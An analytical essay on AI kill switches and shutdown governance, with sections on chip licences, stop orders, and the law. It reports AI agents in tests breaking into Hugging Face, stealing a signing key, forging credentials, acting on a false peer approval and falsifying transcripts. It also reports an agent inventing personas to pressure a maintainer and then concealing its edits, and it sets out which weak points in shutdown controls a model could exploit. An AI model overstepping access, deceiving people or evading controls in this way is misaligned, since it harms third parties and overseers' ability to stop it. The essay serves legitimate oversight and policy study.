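In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggests something close to the top row. Each data-centre chip should have to receive a message every minute to keep running. Withholding the message would halt a dangerous system very quickly. But a network that works 99.99% of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year, and any interruption longer than a minute would stop every chip it cut off.

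The table is also based on an allowance that runs down with time. If the chip counts operations instead, as Petrie's off-switch blocks do, an owner can leave it idle and use the saved allowance after the authoriser has refused to renew. Petrie and Aarne mention this risk and suggest requiring usage reports. They also propose a data diode for sites that keep their chips off the internet for security, where frequent renewal would be a burden. A data diode carries data in one direction only, so it could bring licences in without letting any information out.

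Expiry can stop chips for political reasons too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), another part of the FlexHEG report, considers an agreement in which every state must sign each firmware update. If they cannot agree before the old update expires, every device locks down. A state could threaten to withhold its signature to extract concessions. This would be especially dangerous if that state had secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips, since it could then refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.

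The proposed remedy is to let a smaller number of states extend the life of the current firmware. If one signature is enough, a state that has publicly agreed to stricter rules could secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three states must sign, no state can do this alone, but two together could block an extension and make demands of the third. One proposed safeguard is to have chips report their firmware version, but a state could claim that some were lost in transit. Another is for each state to keep its signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that it could not secretly approve two conflicting versions. The details still need research.

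### Who has to act on a stop order

When DigiCert revoked a certificate, one company made the decision, but thousands of customers had to install replacements. An order to stop an AI system may involve more kinds of organisation. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Ji and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options for shutting down an AI system by "intervention level", from chips and buildings up to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the organisations with the technical means to carry out a shutdown. They may not be the company that developed the model.

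Most levels allow both narrow and broad actions. A network operator could block one internet address or many, and a data centre could disconnect one chip or the whole site. Broader actions do more collateral damage. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking their address or their access to the service may be enough. If an AI agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several owners may have to take broad action together.

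Before issuing an order, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who can take that action and how to reach them. They would also need a way to confirm that it worked. A signature on the order doesn't provide any of this. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider a shutdown relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centres, but are unsure whether it is feasible at all if copies have spread to personal computers.

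The number of owners matters most when all of them have to act. Suppose an order goes to four owners, each with an independent 90% chance of acting within an hour. If the system stops only when all four act, the chance of stopping it within the hour is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If any one of them can stop it alone, the chance is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%. But then any of them can also stop it by mistake. If each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 4%.

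An owner who can shut a system down may not want to. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, told Hall that cutting off a system at one site is "technically trivial" but that "incentives are just not aligned" to use such a switch, because a shutdown costs the company money and may help its competitors. As with certificates, the owner would take these losses immediately, while the danger might never arise.

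Making stopping the default can reduce hesitation. OpenAI revised its procedures after its AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that responders must pause an agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that a monitoring alarm is false. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, rather than a longer deadline as it did at DigiCert. People still have to carry out the pause, and OpenAI says it wants to automate shutdown for severe cases.

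### Drills

Since 2025 the certificate industry has required certificate authorities (CAs) to prepare for mass revocation. Each CA must have a plan that covers when to activate it, who does what and how to contact customers, and must test the plan every year (CA/Browser Forum 2025). Mozilla's rules also require CAs to have customers agree by contract to cooperate with revocation deadlines (Wilson 2025, *March 2025 Mozilla News*).

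A Mozilla draft from December 2024 contained the most demanding version of a revocation test, which would have required each CA to revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days (Wilson 2024, *MRSP 3.0*). If customers could not replace 10% of a CA's certificates in time, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them, but at 1% the chance would be only 26%. Revoking 30 certificates also would not show what happens when thousands of customers ask for help on the same day, which was DigiCert's main difficulty.

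Frequent renewal is practice for an emergency. Let's Encrypt's customers replaced 1.7 million certificates in under 48 hours because most already had software that renewed them every few months. With AI chips, an authoriser could refuse licences to a few randomly chosen chips each month. This would show the authoriser whether the chips stop, and the operator whether its services can run without them. A hospital would still need to rehearse working without its entire AI service, because removing a few chips at a time would not test that.

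### Throttling and partial shutdown

People are more willing to order a stop when it will disrupt less, so a control that can stop part of a system may be used sooner than one that can only stop everything. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to be able to throttle their systems as well as suspend them or shut them down.

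Throttling works best against activities that need a lot of computing power. If a training run has 30 days left and the authority cuts its chips to a tenth of their speed, the rest of the run will take 300 days, which gives people time to investigate. An agent that already has a stolen password may need only a few seconds of computing to use it, so slowing the agent down would achieve little.

*International Security Applications* suggests dividing chips by purpose. Chips for AI research would need continuing approval from all the states in an agreement. Chips that run existing services would fall back on a baseline ruleset that allowed them to keep running but prohibited research. Hospitals and banks would then keep running during a dispute between states or a halt to new training. According to the proposal, such rules would probably be very hard to build into early devices. They would also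 not help if the dangerous model were already in service, because it would be running on chips that the agreement had promised to leave on.

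## Which of these weak points could a capable model exploit?

People caused nearly all the failures described so far. In 2026, AI models began to exploit some of the same weaknesses on their own. These incidents involved signing keys, false approvals, tampered software and late decisions to stop. None involved a cryptographic off-switch, because no AI chip has one yet.

### The Hugging Face incident

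In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. The models worked as agents in a sandbox that OpenAI had cut off from the internet, without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release.

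Agents got onto the internet on 8 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they found publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face and other services, and used some of them. From 11 to 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they collected more credentials and downloaded private code. Nobody had told them to attack the company; they were trying to pass OpenAI's test, parts of which may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

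OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. Their figures are approximate because they spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

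The agents went from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours over a weekend. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eleven days after agents reached the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to the test but said there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed an internal server that supplied them with software. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server. They revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The response leaders did not know about the messages, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back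 on the internet less than 48 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

### Revoking the credentials and stopping the models

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials but did not yet know whose agents had taken them. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

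On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, that is how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same attack.

Hugging Face could cancel a stolen credential without knowing who had it, but a stolen signing key caused OpenAI more trouble. On 13 July, agents obtained the key that OpenAI's software server used to sign administrator credentials and forged one that the server accepted. Six days later, agents running on a different unreleased model found a copy of the key that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to gain administrator access. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created, but that alone would not have been enough,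 because anyone with the key could have signed new credentials. OpenAI also began rebuilding the affected systems and later removed the software server from that research environment.

Stopping the models took longer, although OpenAI owned them and needed no signature or outside approval. It blocked the test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that everything running on the research model's family was off. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. Staff then identified one more little-used version and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alarm.

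OpenAI has since put its riskiest tests behind two independent network barriers. During these tests it now also monitors its models' chain of thought (the written reasoning they produce while they work), as it already did for much of its other work. This monitoring is now compulsory whenever OpenAI trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Severe alerts go to staff at any hour, and the 30-minute pause rule then applies. At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

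OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. In any case, the problem in June was a decision to let the run continue, not a missing alert.

### A maintainer's refusal

A week after OpenAI disclosed its role, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its own tests had also acted against outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran a security challenge 122 times, deliberately allowing internet access and leaving the developers' filters off. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions in total that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

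In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alert, about three days after the behaviour began. It found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

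The person behind the XZ backdoor took more than two years to win a maintainer's trust. This agent had at most three days and failed, but a model loses little when an attempt fails. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI, and that some of the models' attempts to compromise outside systems had succeeded. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

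### The evidence for each weak point

Tests add some evidence on updates and stop orders. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month, made unauthorised attacks on simulated software supply chains, the routes by which code reaches its users, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated a chip that can slow an AI model on command.

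| Weak point | Real incidents | Tests | Not shown by this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | OpenAI: agents took a signing key and forged credentials with it | Sambrook and Sovio: attackers got agents to reveal a key in an ordinary file in 8 of 36 attempts | Theft of an offline key: the one in OpenAI's report was on a networked server |
| Approvals | OpenAI: an agent treated another agent's message as permission to attack | Sambrook and Sovio: attackers got agents to request a false signature in 18 of 108 attempts | How often human approvers are fooled: nobody answered the requests in Sambrook and Sovio's tests |
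| Staff | AISI: an agent used false identities to press a maintainer | Czybik and colleagues: 10% of recipients clicked on AI-written emails and 24% on a researcher's | A successful deception in the real incident: AISI's maintainer refused |
| Updates | AISI: an agent proposed malicious code to a public project | AISI: GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models | Harm to users: the project in AISI's report did not accept the code |
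| Stop orders | OpenAI: staff let a run continue after an alert, and the last model version stopped ten days after a later one | Ma and Forzani: a simulated chip settled at a lower speed within 80,000 clock cycles | A model trying to defeat the control: Ma and Forzani simulated ordinary AI work |

The key theft most closely matches a weakness in the proposed AI controls, because a licence authoriser would also need a signing key that is active all day. A hardware security module would have made the key harder to copy but would not have stopped an intruder that could send requests to the module, as at DigiNotar.

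One of OpenAI's agents reasoned that the user's request did not cover attacking Hugging Face's real systems, and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the attack, then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this false approval as authorisation and carried on. The deadline applied the same kind of pressure as a human caller who demands a password reset before an urgent meeting.

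Anyone who plans to use an AI model as a second approver should therefore test whether it checks where an instruction came from. Cryptography would help. If agents accepted permission only with their operator's valid signature, another agent could not grant it, as long as no agent could reach the signing key.

For stop orders, people caused the delay in June by deciding that the run could continue. The last model version stayed on until 29 July because staff had not identified it earlier. To stop a particular model, a lab has to know where every copy is. A chip licence stops whatever is running on the chip, so the authoriser needs a list of chips rather than models, but it also stops any harmless work on the same chips.

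An authority might also rely on a lab's records to decide whether to renew a licence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. Usage reports are safer if they come from equipment the model cannot write to.

### Access that people grant

A model can exploit most of these weak points only if it already has some access:

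- To copy or use a signing key, it needs a route to the machine that holds the key.
- To approve something false, it needs a job as a signer or reviewer, or some control over what the signers see.
- To deceive staff, it needs only a way to send messages, which any agent with email or open internet access has.
- To tamper with an update, it has to write, review or build code. Many labs already give models this work, but signing the finished file is a separate permission.
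- To block a stop order, it needs control of the machine or network that receives the order.

This suggests a simple defence, which is to give models only the access they need. For example, an authoriser could use AI agents to answer routine email but keep them away from the servers that sign licences.

The July incident shows why that is hard. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for the harmless purpose of fetching software, and had not expected it to give them access to anything else. It had never given them the Hugging Face credentials, which strangers had exposed in public, and it could not cancel those. A list of the permissions a lab has granted will therefore miss some of the access its models can get.

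Some outsiders think that talk of rogue models obscures these human choices. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, quotes Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep, who pointed out that humans, not the AI, designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and decided to continue after the warnings. His point is fair but not entirely reassuring, because the same kinds of people would run an AI control, under the same pressure to keep useful systems working.

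### How able are the models?

Official and independent tests show a rapid rise in ability. AISI measures it with a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, almost a sixfold increase each year. AISI warns that this describes past results and is not a forecast.

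According to OpenAI's system card (OpenAI, 2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can do this kind of work "without a person guiding each step", given the right tools and access.

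*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside company that tests the security abilities of AI models, reports that the average success rate on one set of scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. Astra also found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real systems. But it did not solve most of the medium and hard challenges on real software and hardware, and it solved none in the most difficult category, "Elite".

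These results are compatible with OpenAI's "Critical" rating. A model can break into many well-protected systems and still fail against most of the hardest ones. A criminal looking for any victim needs only one success, but a model trying to defeat an off-switch would have to succeed against a particular target, which a government would presumably protect unusually well.

Test scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier than a well-run real network. But standard tests also limit how long a model can work. AISI and Irregular found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger, whereas earlier models stopped improving. A short test may therefore underestimate a model that someone leaves running for weeks.

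An authority would have to consider users of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as well as the companies with the best models. AISI also found that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured in 2025. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so an authority cannot assume that the developer's restrictions will still be there.

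### Ability and inclination

A model that can attack a control will not necessarily do so. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model tries to compromise outside systems during these security exercises. With the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the rate fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more. A hundredfold reduction would cut the number of agents that joined the attack from 700 to about seven. The number might be even lower, since agents influenced one another and there would have been fewer attackers to influence the rest. But labs run so many agents that even a low rate could produce some attempts.

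Some of the agents that found the message board in July declined to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". In AISI's case, it is unclear how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, because it may at times have believed they were part of the exercise. Ma and Forzani cite earlier research in which frontier models tried to avoid being shut down.

In both July incidents, the agents broke rules to complete an assigned task. A model might therefore interfere with a control because it kept the model from finishing a task, without any lasting hostility towards its operators. OpenAI is now training models to recognise an impossible task and stop, which should make this behaviour less likely. AISI's September result, though it comes from simulations, is a reason not to assume that the behaviour will disappear as models improve.

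### Models as insiders

On the more worried reading, a capable model is more like a dishonest employee than a burglar. It may already have credentials, write the company's code and work through the night. The July agents moved across Hugging Face's systems in hours, while people took days to connect the evidence. One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

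Ma and Forzani design their throttle for this kind of insider. Ordinary access control is based on the assumption that an accountable person started each program, so checking that person's permissions is enough. They argue that an AI agent breaks this assumption because an honest user can launch a model whose aims differ from the user's. If the model has broad access to the computer, it may also be able to reach software meant to restrain it.

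They would therefore build the restraint into the chip's circuits, with no connection that software can use. It is a throttle that reduces the model's use of the chip's fast memory. In simulations of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, cutting a memory resource to an eighth lowered performance by up to 80%, so a job would take up to five times as long. Some settings mainly slow the model while it reads its input, and others while it writes an answer. The chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond at about 1.4 billion cycles a second.

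The design is meant to be impossible to bypass, but it assumes that an adversary with physical access to the chip cannot alter its circuits. Petrie, by contrast, spends much of his effort on adversaries who try to do that. Somebody or something must also decide when to slow the model down. The chip could recognise dangerous behaviour itself, which would require advances in understanding how models work, or it could respond to a signed command from a trusted authority. Ma and Forzani acknowledge that a model or a person might try to block that command. A model that could not reach the throttle might still be able to reach the authority's staff, keys or network connection.

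Sceptics of the insider argument can point out that a model cannot physically open a safe, attend a key ceremony or rewire a chip. The key that OpenAI's agents stole was on a networked server, so the theft is little evidence that a model could steal a root key kept offline in a guarded building. A model would also face several largely unrelated obstacles if the members of a quorum checked an order on separate machines.

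The computer that signs daily licences has to stay online, so it would not have this protection. Even offline equipment runs software that somebody wrote elsewhere. At eMudhra, a faulty script ruined keys inside certified devices. An authority that let a model write its ceremony scripts would therefore need people to check them independently.

Models also help defenders. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says so in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), and adds that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI raise money. Hugging Face detected the July attack with the help of language models, then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models for the analysis, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.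 It had to use an open-weight model on its own machines, and advised other organisations to have one ready in advance.

AI chip designers would benefit most from such help before manufacturing starts, because nobody can repair circuits like Petrie's afterwards and a hostile model may find the same flaw as a friendly one.

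## Which could a lab exploit if it wanted to keep running?

An outsider who wants to defeat an off-switch has to gain control of keys, people or machines that a company running advanced AI models may already control. The company may own the chips, employ the operators who would carry out a stop order, install the software that receives the order, and keep the records that officials would consult before issuing one. If it also holds the signing key, it can approve its own continued operation.

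There is no public evidence that any lab has used this position to evade a shutdown, and in June 2026 two labs complied with government demands they objected to. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic said the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm (Perez 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after it had trained a filter to block the bypass. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's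 request.

These cases are only somewhat reassuring. Anyone could see whether Fable 5 was available, so customers and reporters would have noticed if Anthropic had ignored the order. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a lab had stopped a training run or an internal test.

### What a lab may already control

A lab's managers have a financial reason to avoid a shutdown, and they may believe the alarm is false. They could therefore delay, dispute or narrowly interpret a shutdown order without intending to deceive anyone.

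| What the lab may control | How this could keep a system running | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The signing key | The lab renews its own licences, or never signs a stop order | An outside body holds the key |
| The operators | Staff wait for a manager's approval before acting | Named staff have a legal duty to act at once |
| The update channel | A new version omits the shutdown command | Only an outside body can sign the enforcing code |
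| The chips | The lab puts off updates or alters the hardware | Licences require current firmware, and inspectors check the chips |
| The evidence | Officials never learn of a reason to stop | Outsiders collect their own evidence |

The last row is the only one a lab could exploit without breaking or changing anything. Even a perfect off-switch is useless if nobody with authority over it knows there is a reason to press it. DigiNotar kept quiet about its break-in for weeks, and British banks told customers that the banks' systems could not be at fault.

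Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, divides any power to stop a machine into four parts: the technical means, the authority to use them, the evidence that justifies using them, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. Anyone near an escalator can see the danger and press the stop button. An AI company may control all four parts in its own lab, in which case it would decide whether its own conduct had met the conditions for a shutdown.

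### WoSign, 2016

The closest precedent for a key-holder breaking its own rules is WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority that all the main browsers trusted. The industry had banned new website certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing method of computing fingerprints, from 1 January 2016. Browsers could recognise a forbidden certificate by its issue date, but the authority writes that date itself. After the ban, WoSign issued more than 60 SHA-1 certificates with valid signatures and dated them December 2015.

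WoSign had also bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, without telling Mozilla, whose rules required CAs to report a change of ownership.

In August 2016 Mozilla published a list of concerns about WoSign and invited public discussion. One was that a man who controlled only a single subdomain at GitHub had obtained a certificate for GitHub's main address. Researchers then searched transparency logs, scans of the web and company registers. Many of the certificates they suspected of being backdated were dated Sunday, 20 December 2015. An Australian payments company was using a StartCom certificate with that date, although the evidence suggested that StartCom had created it in the middle of 2016. Company records showed that WoSign had bought StartCom. According to Mozilla's announcement that October, representatives of the two companies denied both the backdating and the purchase until there was enough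 evidence against them.

Mozilla decided that Firefox would reject any WoSign or StartCom certificate dated after 21 October 2016. Google and Apple took similar steps. WoSign could have evaded this rule by backdating more certificates, so Mozilla warned that it would immediately withdraw all trust if it found another case. It also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign. WoSign's majority owner, the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, removed the chief executive. Browser makers later dropped the companies' root certificates, and StartCom announced in November 2017 that it would close.

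The sanction worked because browser makers could impose it without WoSign's help. WoSign's certificates were of little use if browsers rejected them, and existing customers had time to switch providers. A regulator could have similar power over an AI lab if the lab needed something the regulator could withhold, such as licences for its chips.

Finding the evidence would be harder than it was with WoSign, whose certificates were on public websites where anyone could collect them. A chip licence might never leave the data centre that used it. A lab that signed its own licences could therefore approve extra use without outsiders seeing any trace, unless its chips accepted only licences from a public log.

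### The disputed launch codes

A key-holder can also leave a lock in place but make it easy to open. Bruce Blair, a launch officer for American Minuteman nuclear missiles in the 1970s, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had kept their eight-digit unlock code at all zeros until 1977. In his account, commanders worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock that might block a genuine order in wartime.

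The Air Force denied Blair's account, telling Congress that no Minuteman missile had ever used a code of eight zeros, Foreign Policy magazine reported in 2014. Blair had first-hand experience, but the Air Force had the records. Because the codes were secret, outsiders cannot tell who is right, so the story is weak evidence that a military defeated its own lock.

An AI lab could plausibly also have the motive Blair described. A lab that feared a wrongful stop might set a very long licence period or keep a spare approval on file. Drills in which the authoriser refuses a few licences could reveal either workaround without exposing any secrets.

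### The law in December 2026

American law gives officials no general power to halt a running AI system. Perez found no AI-specific instrument in the United States that grants this power, and the order to Anthropic relied on export controls. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but does not specify who may order its use or when operation may resume.

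The AI Kill Switch Act would create such a power in the United States. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Congress had not passed it by early December. Feldgoise and colleagues link to two other kill-switch bills.

Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), developers would keep the switch and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. The main rules apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The procedure would run as follows:

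1. The company maintains the ability to stop its model, cut off users or shut the system down.
2. It reports a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
3. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred, and orders a proportionate response.
4. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the model and its records, and confirms that it has complied.
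5. The government checks compliance through an audit, monitoring data or an inspection.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill does not specify whether the court could suspend the order, so a lab or its customers might seek a court order like the one that delayed DigiCert's revocations.

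The bill's definition of an incident includes several kinds of misconduct that only the lab is likely to see, such as a model hiding its abilities from a monitor or interfering with a shutdown. The 15-day reporting deadline is long for such events. OpenAI's alarm about the Hugging Face attack came on 19 July, so a report would have been due by 3 August, five days after OpenAI shut down the last version of the model. OpenAI went public on 21 July, but a less forthcoming lab could have waited until the deadline.

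It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered that attack, although its sponsors cite it as a reason for the law. The definition excludes events within "red-teaming or other structured testing", so a lab could argue that the attack was part of a test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The rules may also not apply because they cover companies that make the technology available to others, and the model that did most of the damage was for internal research. Congress could close both gaps with a few words.

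Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to a report on his office's website. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes another difficult case, in which a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it and runs it in rented space, leaving the original developer with no control over it. If the firm earns less than $500 million from the model, the bill would not require it to maintain a switch.

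Separately, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and would require independent testing throughout a model's training and use (Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026)). They are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

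The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the argument that Britain would remain exposed to systems "created in the US". That is a fair objection to a switch that works in only one country, but a British order could still apply to data centres in Britain.

### What is $20 million a day to a large lab?

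The bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions, including by defying an order. The larger fine would total at most $7.3 billion over a year. OpenAI put its annualised revenue (a recent period's sales projected over a year) at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic put its own at more than $30 billion in April 2026.

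| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | Maximum daily fine as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million, the bill's threshold | $1.4 million | about 15 times revenue |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 100% |
| $20 billion | $55 million | 37% |
| $30 billion | $82 million | 24% |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 15% |
| $100 billion | $274 million | 7% |

The fine would ruin a company that barely met the threshold, but the largest labs could pay it out of revenue for some time. They would lose less than their full revenue by obeying, though, because an order might affect only one model and stopping it would reduce operating costs.

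Suppose a lab with $30 billion in annual revenue, or about $82 million a day, earns half of it from the model in question and keeps 40% of that half after paying for computing. Obeying would cost the lab $82 million × 0.5 × 0.4, or about $16 million a day. The maximum fine is larger, but a lab that considered only money would still disobey unless it thought it had more than about an 80% chance of having to pay. At $50 billion in revenue, obeying would cost about $27 million a day, so disobeying would be cheaper even if the lab were certain to be fined.

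The shares are invented. Besides the fine, the Attorney General could sue, and a company that defied a court order would risk punishment for contempt. Customers and investors might also leave. But $20 million is the maximum fine, and the government would first have to hold a hearing and consider good-faith efforts.

A fine set as a percentage of turnover would grow with the company. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. For a company with $30 billion in turnover, the maximum is $900 million, equal to 45 days of fines at the American bill's maximum rate.

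The gap between the bill's two penalty rates may matter more than their size, because it gives labs a reason to hide incidents. Failing to report an incident falls under the $2 million daily rate. A lab that hid an incident for 100 days past the deadline would risk $200 million, while one that defied an order for 100 days would risk $2 billion. Without the report, there might never be an order. Congress could remove this incentive by applying the higher rate to deliberate concealment.

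If a lab refused an order outright, the government would probably have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's electricity quickly. Cutting it might not work either, since in two recent events data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

### Who should hold the switch?

Leaving the switch with the lab, as the AI Kill Switch Act would, has practical advantages. The lab knows its systems best, can act without waiting for an outsider, and can choose a narrow measure over a broad one. Officials who shut down the wrong servers could disrupt a hospital without stopping the dangerous model. But the lab would lose money by acting.

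Perez wants several bodies to be able to stop a system at different points, with emergency public authority over computing infrastructure and a legal right for outside evaluators to see the evidence. Perez's analysis of 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, classified by two language models, partly supports this proposal. In roughly 80% of the incidents, nobody stopped the system. Legal authority was usually missing in cases such as fraud and deepfakes where a stop had been possible, while the technical means were usually missing in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. Reported incidents are not a random sample, and few resemble a lab resisting an order, but the result suggests that neither new laws nor new technical controls would be enough alone.

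Government control rests on vague authority. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, that the order to Anthropic revealed enormous government power with no coherent legal standard for using it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026), also in Lawfare, warns that it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The Trump administration's framework for reviewing advanced models was also unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

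A lab that wants to keep running can exploit vague rules by disputing whether an order is valid. Vague rules also make it easier for officials to threaten a shutdown for political reasons. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide some protection through its list of incidents, its requirement of proportionate action, a report to Congress and court review. But the Secretary who issued the order would also hear the first appeal. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen oppose the idea of a kill switch more fundamentally in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026).

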